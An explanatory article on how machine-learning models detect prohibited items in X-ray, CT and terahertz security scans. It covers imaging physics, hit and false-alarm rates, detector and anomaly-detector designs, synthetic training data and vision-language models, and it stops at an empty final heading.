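# Machine learning on X-ray and terahertz inspection scans: accuracy and the risk of disguised threats

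## What do X-ray and terahertz scans show, and how is detection measured?

X-ray, terahertz and millimetre-wave scanners make images of what is inside a closed object or under a person's clothes without physical contact. Airports, customs offices, post offices and stadiums use X-ray machines to look for weapons and explosives in bags, parcels and containers. People still do most of the inspection, relying on training and experience, according to *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025). Software that learns from example images now helps by marking suspicious areas of a scan. *Towards Automatic Threat Detection*, a survey by Akcay and Breckon (2020), dates the first commercial systems of this kind to 2019 or 2020.

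The research covers four main settings: cabin and checked bags, cargo, people, and electronic parts. Bags move through scanners quickly. The machine that produced the images for *STING-BEE* (2025), a project on baggage-screening models, has a belt that travels 22 cm a second, so a 60 cm suitcase goes through in under three seconds. Cargo scanners have to see through a loaded container, so they use photons of several million electronvolts (a unit of energy), compared with at most about 150 thousand in a baggage machine. Radiation dose and privacy limit how people can be scanned. An electronic part can stay in the scanner for minutes or hours, so the inspector can scan it more slowly to get more detail.

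### How an X-ray image forms

A baggage scanner has an X-ray tube on one side of the tunnel and a row of detectors on the other. Whatever lies between them weakens the beam, and each detector measures what is left:

I = I₀ · exp(−μx)

Here I₀ is the intensity entering the object, I is the intensity leaving it, x is the thickness of the material, and μ is its attenuation coefficient, a measure of how strongly the material weakens the beam per centimetre. Layers of equal thickness each remove the same fraction of the beam that reaches them. If μx is 1, 37% of the beam gets through, and at twice the thickness 14% does.

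The coefficient depends on the material and the beam. Bhowmik, Gaus and Breckon (2021), in *On the impact of using X-ray energy response imagery for object detection*, write it as μ = α(Z, E)ρ, where ρ is the material's density, Z is its atomic number (the number of protons in each nucleus) and E is the photon energy. Engineers look up α, the mass attenuation coefficient, in tables. The standard tables, *X-Ray Mass Attenuation Coefficients* (Hubbell and Seltzer, 1996), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, list values for elements 1 to 92 at energies from 1,000 to 20 million electronvolts, which covers both baggage and cargo machines.

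The exponential formula is exact only for photons of a single energy. An X-ray tube emits photons of many energies, and matter removes the low-energy ones first, so the beam that leaves a thick object is on average more penetrating than the one that entered. This effect is called beam hardening. *Correction of beam hardening in X-ray radiograms* (2018) sets out how the grey level of a pixel then depends on the tube's spectrum and the detector's sensitivity as well as on the object. Two makes of scanner can therefore give different grey levels for the same suitcase, which is one reason software trained on one make may do worse on another.

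Overlap causes more trouble. A photograph records light that bounces off the nearest surface, so a book in front of a cup hides the cup. In an X-ray image both appear, one on top of the other, because the exponents add:

I = I₀ · exp(−(μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ + …))

Each pixel in an X-ray image records the total absorption along the line from the tube to the detector, and many different contents can produce the same total. If two stacked objects each let half the beam through, a quarter reaches the detector. The result would be the same if their order were reversed, or if a single object of twice the thickness took their place. Anyone who reads the image has to distinguish separate objects even though their outlines cross and their shades deepen where they overlap. In *CRaFT-XDet*, Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) name this mixing of boundaries, structures and materials as a reason why finding prohibited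 items in X-ray images is considerably harder than analysing ordinary photographs.

### Two energies, more angles

Most baggage scanners measure each point with both low-energy and high-energy photons, and comparing the two measurements gives some information about the material. At these energies, matter weakens the beam mainly through photoelectric absorption, in which an atom absorbs the photon, and Compton scattering, in which an electron deflects the photon out of the beam. *XSeg* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives photoelectric absorption as proportional to Z³/E³ and Compton scattering as proportional to 1/E, where Z is the atomic number and E is the photon energy. Doubling the atomic number therefore raises photoelectric absorption eightfold, while doubling the photon energy reduces it to an eighth. As a result, the low-energy image depends strongly on which atoms are present, and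 the high-energy image depends mostly on how much matter there is.

At each energy, ln(I₀/I) equals μx. Dividing the low-energy value by the high-energy value cancels the thickness x, since both beams crossed the same object, and cancels the density too. The remaining ratio depends only on the atoms in the object. The scanner's software uses it to estimate an effective atomic number, roughly the atomic number of a pure element that would weaken the two beams in the same proportion. Bhowmik and colleagues calculate this number as K′(μₚ/μ꜀)^(1/n), where μₚ and μ꜀ are the photoelectric and Compton parts of the attenuation and K′ and n are constants. A look-up table then converts intensity and effective atomic number into a colour. In the common scheme, organic materials appear orange and metals blue, although the shades differ between makes of scanner.

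A flat dual-energy image cannot separate density from thickness, because the two affect the beam only through their product. Where two materials overlap, the material estimate is also a blend that may match neither, and Gao and colleagues treat the resulting false colours as a basic limit on current software. Some algorithms try to separate the overlapping materials. One method in the review *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) first classifies a region as one material or two overlapping ones. If there are two, it splits the signal between them with mathematics that hospitals use to separate bone from soft tissue. Cargo scanning also relies on different physics. At millions of electronvolts the photoelectric effect fades, and the signal instead depends on atomic number through pair production, in which a photon turns into an electron and a positron.

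Bhowmik and colleagues trained four detection networks on different versions of 7,022 scans showing six kinds of object, such as laptops, irons and bottles. They scored the networks by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many objects a model finds with how many of its detections are right. The best network reached 0.693 on the coloured images but only 0.627 on images of the material estimate (effective atomic number) alone, perhaps because objects there stood out poorly from the background. Supplying every version together raised the best score slightly, to 0.700.

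The more direct remedy for overlap is to scan from another angle. Objects that overlap when seen from above may appear separate from the side, and Akcay and Breckon list multiple viewpoints among the features of the most advanced machines. Computed tomography (CT) uses many more angles. In the checkpoint CT machines that the US Transportation Security Administration has been installing, an X-ray camera spins round the belt and takes hundreds of images (TSA, 2020). A computer then calculates the attenuation in each small cell of the bag.

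A simple example shows how scanning from more angles helps. Suppose a bag has four cells in a square, with attenuations of 3 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 2 in the bottom row. A beam from above gives the column totals, 3 and 3, and a beam from the side gives the row totals, 4 and 2. A bag with 2 and 2 in the top row and 1 and 1 in the bottom row produces the same four totals. A third beam along the diagonal from top left to bottom right distinguishes them, because the total is 5 for the first bag and 3 for the second. A CT scanner solves the same kind of problem for a very large number of cells. Because the size of each cell is known, thickness is no longer an unknown. The result is a three-dimensional image that an officer can rotate 360 degrees, as TSA's *Computed Tomography* describes.

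CT costs more and takes longer, and in 2025 the great majority of X-ray scanners in use still produced flat images, according to *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*. American checkpoints are adopting CT faster than that suggests. The travel magazine Afar reported 1,162 CT scanners at 296 US airports as of 6 July 2026, though many airports still used both CT and older machines.

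### Terahertz and millimetre waves

Terahertz and millimetre waves lie between infrared light and the microwaves of ordinary radar. *Emerging Approaches for THz Array Imaging* (Smith and Torlak, 2023) defines millimetre waves as 30 to 300 gigahertz (wavelengths of 10 mm to 1 mm) and terahertz waves as 300 to 3,000 gigahertz (1 mm to 0.1 mm). A terahertz photon carries a few thousandths of an electronvolt, millions of times less than an X-ray photon and far too little to knock an electron out of an atom. Terahertz radiation is therefore non-ionising, which makes it attractive for scanning people.

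Many of these scanners work as radar, sending out waves and recording the echo. Clothing reflects little, while metals and the human body reflect more, according to *Airport Passenger Screening Using Millimeter Wave Machines* (2017), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. An object under a shirt can therefore appear as a change in the echo from beneath the cloth.

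In 2008 TSA introduced airport body scanners from the company Rapiscan that recorded X-rays scattered back from the passenger. The public worried about the radiation and about the images of their bodies. Congress then required every body scanner to have software that marks possible threats on a generic figure, more to protect privacy than to improve accuracy. Rapiscan did not meet that requirement by the June 2013 deadline, and all 250 of its units were removed from US airports, according to the National Academies. Millimetre-wave machines replaced them.

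Terahertz waves make the molecules of certain materials vibrate, each material at its own frequencies, so a scan across many frequencies can indicate an object's composition as well as its shape. Smith and Torlak rate millimetre waves as poor at indicating the composition of explosives and similar materials. But terahertz waves weaken faster in air than millimetre waves and need more complex hardware, which has mostly limited them to short distances and laboratories.

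The short range of terahertz scanning is not a problem when inspecting a packaged electronic part on a bench. Many plastic and ceramic housings let through enough terahertz radiation to be useful. Each boundary between layers reflects a small echo, and the echo's delay gives the depth of the boundary. An X-ray image of the same part shows the metal strongly and the plastic only faintly.

X-ray scans can show finer detail than terahertz or millimetre-wave scans. Ordinary optics cannot separate details much finer than half a wavelength, so terahertz images resolve tenths of a millimetre at best and millimetre-wave images roughly whole millimetres. Scanners get near these limits with synthetic aperture radar, which moves a small antenna past the target and combines the echoes as if one large antenna had received them. Depth resolution is c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the width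 of the frequency band the scanner sweeps. A 4 GHz sweep separates surfaces about 4 cm apart, and a 400 GHz sweep, which Smith and Torlak regard as within reach of terahertz systems, separates surfaces 0.4 mm apart. X-ray wavelengths are smaller than an atom, so the practical limits on X-ray resolution are the size of the detector elements and of the spot that emits the beam. The laboratory CT scanner in *STING-BEE* resolves 0.05 to 0.2 mm, and specialised machines for electronics resolve much finer detail.

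### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

An operator or model can miss a threat or flag a harmless scan, so detection is measured with two rates. The hit rate, or detection rate, is the share of scans containing a threat that are flagged. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless scans that are flagged. Neither rate means much without the other, since an inspector who flagged every bag would score 100% on both. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less informative when threats are rare, because a machine that never flagged anything would be correct almost every time.

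Researchers relate the hit rate to the false-alarm rate with signal detection theory, which *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) explains and tests. The theory assumes that the inspector, whether a person or a program, reduces each scan to one number, the strength of the evidence for a threat. Scans with threats give higher numbers on average, but the bell curves for scans with and without threats overlap. The inspector sets a threshold and flags everything above it. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but also stops more harmless bags. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

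Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two bell curves, in units of their standard deviation:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64, which gives a d′ of about 2.9. Holding d′ there and moving only the threshold produces these results:

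| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Harmless bags stopped, per 1,000 | Threats missed, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 10 | 27 |
| 5% | 90% | 50 | 10 |
| 10% | 95% | 100 | 5 |
| 20% | 98% | 200 | 2 |

The inspector is equally good in all four rows. A supplier who quotes the 98% without the 20% tells the buyer very little. How many flagged bags really hold a threat also depends on prevalence, the share of all scans that contain a threat.

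Professional screeners also catch more threats when they accept more false alarms. Sterchi and colleagues gave 31 certified airport screeners 128 baggage images, half of which contained a prohibited item. For part of the test the screeners decided as they would at work; for the rest they were to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Ten hardly changed their behaviour and were excluded from the analysis. Among the other 21, the hit rate for items familiar from training rose from 79% to 90%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%. Eye-tracking gave no sign that they had looked at the hidden items more often; they had become more willing to flag bags. For items of the same general kinds that they had not met in training, the hit rate was 58% under the normal rule and 71% under the stricter one, at the same false-alarm rates. Hit rates therefore depend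 on which threats are tested, and in this experiment they were about 20 percentage points lower for unfamiliar items.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in d′, which should stay constant when only the threshold moves. It fell from 2.25 to 2.01 for familiar items and from 1.63 to 1.27 for new ones. The likely reason is that threats vary in difficulty, which makes the bell curve for scans with threats wider than the one for harmless scans, while d′ assumes equal widths. For new items, the group averages were a 58% hit rate and a 9% false alarm rate. A constant d′ based on those averages predicts a hit rate of 81% when false alarms reach 25%, but the screeners' actual hit rate was 71%.

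Sterchi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a second measure next to d′. Called dₐ, it allows for unequal widths through a slope s, the standard deviation of the harmless curve divided by that of the threat curve:

dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) · [z(hit rate) − s · z(false-alarm rate)]

With s set to 0.6, a value from earlier studies, dₐ did not change significantly between the two instructions. The same extrapolation for new items gives 73%, close to the screeners' actual result. In a second experiment with 124 screeners, the average slope was 0.54. The researchers suggest 0.5 as a default but caution against using it everywhere, since a few studies of similar tasks have found no sign of unequal widths and one suggests the opposite. When two inspectors have different false-alarm rates, a gap in d′ may come partly from their thresholds, so it is safer to compare their hit rates at the same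 false-alarm rate.

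## How do learned models flag a suspicious scan?

Like the inspector in signal detection theory, a learned model reduces each scan to one number and flags the scan if that number exceeds a threshold. A threat recogniser learns from labelled examples of known threats, and its number reflects how closely some part of the scan resembles one of them. An anomaly detector learns mostly or only from normal scans, and its number reflects how far a new scan departs from them.

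### One scan through a threat recogniser

A learned model can label the whole scan, draw boxes around objects or outline them pixel by pixel. Most research has gone into drawing boxes, a task called object detection, according to *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*.

The scan enters the model as a grid of pixels, with one or more numbers, called channels, for each pixel. A coloured baggage image has three channels, for red, green and blue. Hossain and colleagues point out that most methods treat dual-energy scans as ordinary colour photographs. That lets engineers start from a network already trained on photographs, but the colours are only the scanner's rendering of its two measurements, which engineers can also feed in directly. Akcay and Breckon describe cargo experiments by Rogers and colleagues in which a network with two input channels classified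 95% of image patches correctly, compared with 90% for one channel. Many of the inputs Rogers and colleagues tried were logarithms of the measurements. Taking logarithms makes the effects of overlapping objects add up, which probably makes the objects easier for a network to separate.

The first part of the network, the backbone, extracts features. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), it uses filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image, multiplying the pixels beneath them and adding up the results. A filter with two weights, −1 and +1, applied to a row of grey values 200, 200, 80, 80, gives 0, −120, 0, so it responds only where the brightness changes, at the edge of an object. A real network has many filters in successive layers, and training sets their weights. Early layers respond to edges, and later ones to combinations of edges such as a hinge or a handle. The map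 of responses shrinks along the way. YOLOv8, a widely used CNN detector, halves the map's width and height five times, so a scan 640 pixels wide becomes a grid 20 cells wide.

Shrinking the map helps the network to identify an object but blurs the object's position. The next part, the neck, therefore enlarges the coarse maps and merges them with finer ones from earlier layers. The last part, the head, turns the merged maps into boxes and labels. *Evaluation of a Dual Convolutional Neural Network Architecture for Object-wise Anomaly Detection* (Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues, 2019) describes Faster R-CNN, an influential two-stage design. At every position on the map, the network scores nine template boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, for the likelihood that each holds an object of any kind. It passes the high-scoring boxes to a second stage, which labels the object and adjusts the edges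 of the box. One-stage designs such as YOLO and RetinaNet find and label objects in a single pass. Speed is rarely an obstacle. Akcay and Breckon cite a YOLO model that processed 68 images a second, far faster than a belt delivers bags.

Suppose the detection head returns three boxes for one suitcase: a knife with a confidence score of 0.91, another knife at 0.84 in almost the same place, and a pair of scissors at 0.30. To find duplicates, the software calculates the intersection over union of two boxes, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Two 10 by 10 boxes, one shifted sideways by 2, share 80 of the 120 units they cover, which gives 0.67. When two boxes for the same class overlap this much, many detectors keep only the one with the higher score, so the 0.84 box disappears. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the screen then shows only the knife, and with a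 threshold of 0.25 it also shows the scissors. Benchmarks use the same overlap measure, and commonly count a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5.

A bag triggers an alarm if any box in it passes the threshold, so the bag's score is in effect its highest box score. For scanners that take several views, one system in Akcay and Breckon's survey merges the views with an "or" rule, which counts a mark in any view. This raises the hit rate, but each extra view also adds another chance of a false alarm.

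A network's scores reflect the mix of scans it was trained on, so a score of 0.91 for a knife does not mean there is a 91% chance of one. All but 949 of the 46,642 scans behind *STING-BEE* contain a threat, whereas almost no bags at a real checkpoint do. Whoever installs the system therefore has to choose the threshold for flagging a bag by testing the system on ordinary traffic.

### From hand-made features to transformers

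Before neural networks took over, engineers designed the features themselves, usually with a method called bag of visual words. An algorithm found distinctive points in the scan and described the area around each with a fixed formula. A clustering program sorted these descriptions into groups, called "visual words". A classifier then learned which word counts indicated an object such as a gun. The counts discard most of the information about where each feature lay, which is a serious loss when an object's shape matters.

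Convolutional networks learn their features from examples instead. Akcay and Breckon describe an early comparison in which researchers adapted AlexNet, a network trained on photographs, to distinguish scans with guns from scans without. They froze its layers one by one, so that fewer of its weights could adjust to X-ray images. Even with every layer frozen, the network clearly beat the bag of visual words, which means that features learned from everyday photographs were already better than those engineers had designed. In a similar comparison on cargo scans, even the worst of the networks beat the older method.

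A convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, use attention instead. The network divides the image into patches, calculates how relevant every other patch is to each one, and combines information from all of them, weighted by relevance. In principle, this lets it connect the two visible ends of a long object whose middle is hidden under something else. However, transformers usually need more training images and computing power than CNNs, which is a drawback in inspection because images are scarce and scans must be processed at conveyor-belt speed.

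Hybrid networks use convolution to capture local detail and attention to relate distant parts of the image. In *X-ray illicit object detection using hybrid CNN-transformer neural network architectures*, Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025) compared three newer combinations of backbone and head with the standard YOLOv8. On two public datasets, the standard network was best or level with the best. On a third dataset, where the researchers trained each model on one scanner and tested it on another, a hybrid backbone with the YOLOv8 head reached a mean average precision of 0.588, against 0.547 for the standard network. The same backbone with a transformer head scored 0.504, the lowest of the four. Attention alone therefore does not make a model robust to a change of scanner, and the backbone and head have to suit each other.

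Hossain and colleagues use attention differently, to relate the low-energy image to the high-energy one. They also try to stop the network from relying on the background. A network may learn that knives tend to appear with a certain kind of clutter or in a certain scanner's colours, a shortcut that fails when the surroundings change. Their dataset does not record which scanner made each image, so they group the images by background and treat each group as if it came from a different scanner. During training they penalise the network when the best way to detect objects differs between groups. This pushes the network towards features that work across scanners, provided that the groups differ in the way scanners do.

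### One scan through an anomaly detector

All of these recognisers need examples of what they must find, but an anomaly detector needs only normal scans. *GANomaly* (Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon, 2018) is a clear early example, though newer methods have overtaken it.

GANomaly takes a small patch of a scan, 64 by 64 pixels, and passes it through three networks in turn. An encoder compresses the patch into a short list of numbers, called an encoding. A decoder tries to rebuild the patch from that list. A second encoder then compresses the rebuilt patch into another list of the same length. If x is the original patch, G_E the first encoder, G the first encoder and decoder together, and E the second encoder, the anomaly score is

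A(x) = ‖G_E(x) − E(G(x))‖₁

The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists.

GANomaly trains only on normal patches, using three penalties. The first grows with the pixel-by-pixel difference between the original and rebuilt patches, and has fifty times the weight of each of the others. The second grows with the distance between the encodings of the two patches. The third uses a fourth network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real patches from rebuilt ones. This penalty grows with the difference between the discriminator's internal responses to the original and rebuilt patches. Networks trained against each other in this way are called a generative adversarial network (GAN), which gives GANomaly its name.

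The researchers' hypothesis is that a decoder trained only on normal patches cannot draw an object it has never had to draw. The first encoding still carries traces of the object. The rebuilt patch lacks it, so the second encoding lacks it too, and the two lists differ. Here is an invented example with encodings of only three numbers (the researchers found that 100 worked best on a test with handwritten digits):

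| Patch | First encoding | Second encoding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothing | 0.8, −0.2, 0.5 | 0.7, −0.1, 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2 |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.3, 0.9, −0.4 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

GANomaly then rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest score in the test set and dividing by the range. If the lowest score is 0.1 and the highest 2.1, the two patches get 0.05 and 0.70, and a threshold of 0.4 flags only the unfamiliar object. The rescaling does not affect a laboratory comparison, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. But it would cause trouble at a checkpoint, because if the highest score were 4.1, the unfamiliar object would drop to 0.35 and pass as normal. A working system would have to fix the scale in advance.

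Akcay and colleagues found that the hypothesis does not always hold. When they left the digit 2 out of the training images, the decoder still drew a good 2 in testing. The encodings differed enough to reveal the anomaly, which is a reason to compare encodings as well as pictures. On X-ray images the decoder failed to draw the threats, as intended. Even so, the area under the ROC curve was only 0.643 on baggage patches showing guns, gun parts and knives (the text of the paper gives 0.666). This means that a randomly chosen threat patch scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 64 times in 100. The area was 0.882 on another dataset, where the threats were whole firearms and the harmless images came from commercial screening.

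A year later the same team published a successor to GANomaly, *Skip-GANomaly* (Akçay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon, 2019), which has direct links between the encoder and the decoder so that fine detail can bypass the compressed encoding. Its score is a weighted average of the difference between the original and rebuilt images and the difference between the discriminator's internal responses to them. Akcay and Breckon's survey gives areas under the curve of 0.940 on the patches and 0.903 on the firearm images, much better than GANomaly on the first dataset and slightly better on the second.

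Researchers call this kind of training semi-supervised or unsupervised, and usage varies even within the same team. No one has to label threats, but someone has to make sure the training scans are harmless. If one contains a threat, the model learns the threat as part of what is normal.

### Why a normal bag is hard to define

The normal appearance of an empty freight container is much simpler to define than that of a packed bag. If people packed 20 objects chosen from 1,000 common kinds, there would be more than 10⁴¹ possible selections, before counting positions, angles and overlaps. Almost every bag is therefore new to the model, which has to distinguish harmless differences from dangerous ones.

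*Towards Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis* (Isaac-Medina, Gaus and colleagues, 2024) explains why the two standard approaches struggle. Methods that rebuild the image, such as GANomaly, make errors on complicated textures and shapes even when nothing is wrong, and those errors look like anomalies. Other methods store features of normal images in a memory bank and measure how far a new image lies from its nearest match. The bank needs to cover the whole range of normal images, and it grows with the dataset.

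Another option is to model normal images statistically. Akcay and Breckon report a method by Griffin and colleagues that extracts features from harmless images with a standard type of network and fits a multidimensional bell curve to those features. The less probable a new image is under that curve, the higher its score. The method reached an area of 0.925 on UK government test images.

A cluttered bag is easier to handle if the model assesses one object at a time. Gaus and colleagues built a system in which one network finds six kinds of everyday object, such as laptops, irons and bottles, and a second classifies each one as normal or abnormal. The second network learned from examples of both normal and altered objects, so it is not a pure anomaly detector, but the task is the same. The researchers scanned 3,534 packed bags. The first network found objects with a mean average precision of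 0.979, but the second network's best accuracy was 66%.

One version of the second network flagged 59% of the altered objects and 28% of the normal ones. When the same type of network judged the whole image without first finding the objects, it flagged 61% of the altered and 43% of the normal ones. The hit rates are almost equal, but the sensitivity d′ is about 0.8 with the object-finding step and 0.5 without it. Another version flagged 77% of the altered objects but also 57% of the normal ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.55.

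Later in 2019, the same research group cut each electronic item in the scan into parts and judged the parts (Bhowmik, Gaus and colleagues, *On the Impact of Object and Sub-component Level Segmentation Strategies*). They reported a hit rate of about 98% and a false-alarm rate of about 3%. This is much better than 66% accuracy, but little of the improvement can come from cutting the items into parts, because that did only marginally better than judging whole objects. Different images and training are more likely reasons. Bhowmik and Breckon (2022), in *Joint Sub-component Level Segmentation and Classification for Anomaly Detection*, combined the two levels in one network, with about 99% hits and 5% false alarms. All these figures are for objects or parts of objects, so the false-alarm rate would be higher for a bag with several electronic items.

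Isaac-Medina and colleagues trained a model to find anything in a scan that looks like an object, using boxes drawn around objects but no labels naming them. The model sorts the objects from the training images into clusters by their features and describes each cluster with a bell curve. To create artificial outliers, it draws 10,000 random points from a cluster's curve and keeps the least likely. A small network then learns to separate real objects from these outliers, so training needs no real examples of anomalies.

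For a new object, the model calculates how well it fits each cluster and combines the answers into a quantity called energy:

E = −log Σ exp(f_k · w_k)

Here f_k is the fit to cluster k and w_k is a learned weight. With three clusters and all weights set to 1, an object with fits of 4, 0 and 0 has an energy of −4.0. An object with fits of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 matches no cluster well and has a higher energy of −1.4, which marks it as more anomalous.

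To test the model, the researchers removed firearms from the training data and checked whether it would still find them. They measured average recall, which is the share of firearms found, averaged over stricter and looser rules for how well the predicted box must fit the object. On one public dataset the model reached 36%, while three earlier methods, all built on detectors that learn named classes, reached less than 1%. On a second dataset the best version scored 59%, compared with 35% for the best earlier method. The trade-off was lower recall on familiar objects in the first dataset, 55% instead of 65%. Because the familiar objects in these datasets were mostly other prohibited items, such as knives, the test shows that the model can detect unfamiliar kinds of object, but not that it can tell a dangerous bag from a harmless one.

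### Recognisers and anomaly detectors compared

A recogniser chooses from a fixed list of object types. On some benchmarks it reaches a mean average precision near 0.9 for the items on that list, and its mark shows the operator what to look for. An object of any other type tends to get low scores for every class, so no mark appears. Class-based methods had a recall of less than 1% on firearms left out of the training data.

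An anomaly detector can flag an unfamiliar threat, but it also flags harmless objects that were missing from its training data. In tests by Isaac-Medina and colleagues, the model flagged tablet computers for this reason. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar objects would pass as normal. If the errors were independent, a bag with ten familiar objects would still have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The professional screeners who could pass a bag only if they recognised everything in it faced the same trade-off between catching unfamiliar threats and raising false alarms.

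The products in use appear to rely on recognizing known threats. Gaus and colleagues note that existing scanners highlight regions whose dual-energy signal matches the profile of a known threat material. Newer software, called an automated prohibited items detection system (APIDS), marks weapons and other banned objects. Akcay and Breckon considered anomaly detectors' performance too limited for real-world use. Their survey describes the field around 2020, however, and manufacturers may have added some anomaly detection since.

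### Where the training images come from

A recogniser needs thousands of labelled threats, and real threats are rare. The largest public baggage dataset, SIXray, has 1,059,231 scans from subway stations, of which only 8,929 contain a prohibited item. Staging scans is slow. According to *Taming Generative Synthetic Data for X-ray Prohibited Item Detection* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), collecting one image takes up to a minute, before several rounds of labelling. Packing, scanning and labelling the collection for *STING-BEE* took about 3,109 hours, or four minutes per scan.

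Because of this imbalance, a network that learns equally from every part of every image can reduce its average error just by becoming surer about harmless background. RetinaNet counters this with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already gets right. In its usual setting, an example for which the network gives the right answer a probability of 90% counts for a hundredth of its ordinary weight, and an example at 50% counts for a quarter.

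Engineers also make artificial images. The oldest technique is threat image projection (TIP), which inserts the image of a threat into a harmless scan. Airports also use it to train and test operators. Under the attenuation formula, if a threat lets through 50% of the beam and the bag behind it 40%, the two together let through 20%. Averaging the two images, a common way to blend photographs, would give 45%, so the bag would look more transparent with the threat in it than without. *OneFocus* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts both images to attenuation values, adds them and converts back. The result is still an approximation, since real X-ray beams contain many energies.

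The evidence on whether synthetic images help is mixed. Wen and colleagues added 3,000 of them, about 6% of their dataset, and their model's accuracy on test questions rose from 64.7% to 72.8%. Akcay and Breckon cite several studies in which projected threats improved detection, but also one in which training on them made detection worse on real scans. This would make sense if synthetic images help when added to real ones but work poorly as a replacement for them.

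Generative models offer more variety than pasting. Early attempts trained two networks against each other, as GANomaly does, to create new images of prohibited items, but around 2020 they could not produce a convincing full scan, according to Akcay and Breckon. Sun and colleagues use a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to generate an image. They give it a real scan, a box marking part of that scan and the name of an item. The model redraws only the inside of the box, which keeps the rest of the bag realistic.

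A generated item rarely fills its box exactly, so the label would be wrong. Sun and colleagues find the pixels that responded most to the item's name during generation and draw a tighter box around them. Generated items also look too clear, and a detector trained on them might fail on crowded bags, so the team blends a piece of the background over each item before the model produces the final image. Their images improved mean average precision by a modest 1.2 percentage points over earlier synthesis methods, without anyone having to cut out or label new threats. One team member works for the Chinese scanner manufacturer Nuctech, so the industry has an interest in the technique.

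Models can also learn from the large stock of unlabelled scans. In self-supervised learning, a network trains on a task that needs no human labels, such as predicting a hidden part of an image from the rest, and learns useful features before it sees a labelled threat. Cani and colleagues cite a recent X-ray detector that starts this way. In a related approach, Isaac-Medina and colleagues' model sorts unlabelled objects into clusters and then trains on the clusters as if they were classes. Unlabelled scans can also help a model handle real traffic. Akcay and Breckon describe work by Sigman and colleagues, who trained a detector on a small labelled set while adjusting its features so that backgrounds from that set and from a large set of ordinary bags became hard to tell apart.

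### Models that answer questions about a scan

Vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model, may make it possible to ask about an item by name, even one that is not on a fixed list. In *STING-BEE*, an image encoder turns the scan into a series of feature vectors, a small network called a projector converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes an answer. It can also give a location by writing four numbers between 0 and 100 for the corners of a box.

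General-purpose models need extra training to flag suspicious scans. *STING-BEE* shows examples of one open model mistaking baggage scans for medical images. *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* (2025) tested larger models on questions about X-ray scans. GPT-4o answered 47.0% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.6%, and the largest version of the open model Qwen3-VL 58.8%. The boxes they drew overlapped poorly with the true ones, averaging at most 0.29 intersection over union. The developers of these models have since released much stronger ones, which may do better.

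*STING-BEE* learned from scans with captions describing the threat, its position and its surroundings. It answered 52.8% of 39,194 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing among four options. It scored lowest, 28%, on questions with a misleading premise. That weakness matters at a checkpoint because most bags contain no threat, so a question like "where is the knife?" would usually have a false premise.

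*OneFocus*, published in 2026, uses 52,124 images with captions covering 28 kinds of prohibited item. Wen and colleagues annotated 20,000 images by hand, then trained a model to caption the rest. People checked a batch of its output, another language model varied the wording, and the captioning model trained again on the result. The finished system answered 72.8% of questions correctly in a test drawn from its own dataset and *STING-BEE*'s. Qwen2.5-VL, the general model it started from, scored 56.9%, and *STING-BEE* scored 47.8%. Some of these questions had only two options, so the scores cannot be compared directly with the earlier 52.8%.

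Part of *OneFocus*'s 25-point lead over *STING-BEE* comes from testing on the kind of images it was trained on. When Wen and colleagues trained *OneFocus* without any *STING-BEE* images and tested it only on that dataset, it answered 48.0% of questions correctly, while *STING-BEE*, which was trained on the dataset, scored 52.8%. With both models trained on the new dataset, *OneFocus* led by 48.0% to 42.4%. The newer design seems better, but by much less than 25 points.

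Wen and colleagues also conclude that general models already extract good enough features from X-ray images, and that the difficulty lies in connecting these features to the right words. They reached this view by retraining one part of a smaller model at a time and measuring how many words its captions shared with reference captions. The score rose from 31 to 56.3 after light retraining of the language model, and to 56.1 after light retraining of the image encoder. Since either part can adapt, the experiment gives little reason to think that the language side is the bottleneck.

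Locating the threat remains the weak point. *OneFocus* reached a mean average precision of 0.322 on its own test images and 0.185 on another public dataset, and it confuses items that look alike. *STING-BEE* argues that imprecise boxes matter less in practice, since any flagged threat leads to a further check. That is reasonable if an officer will open the bag anyway, but imprecise boxes are less helpful when the officer first has to decide from the screen whether the alarm is real.

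Another obstacle is that a vision-language model answers in a sentence, whereas a conventional detector gives every box a score. An airport can move the threshold on that score to balance detections against false alarms. To set a threshold for a vision-language model, engineers would have to derive a score from the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers, then check how that score behaves on ordinary bags.

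## How accurate are the models on X-ray images?

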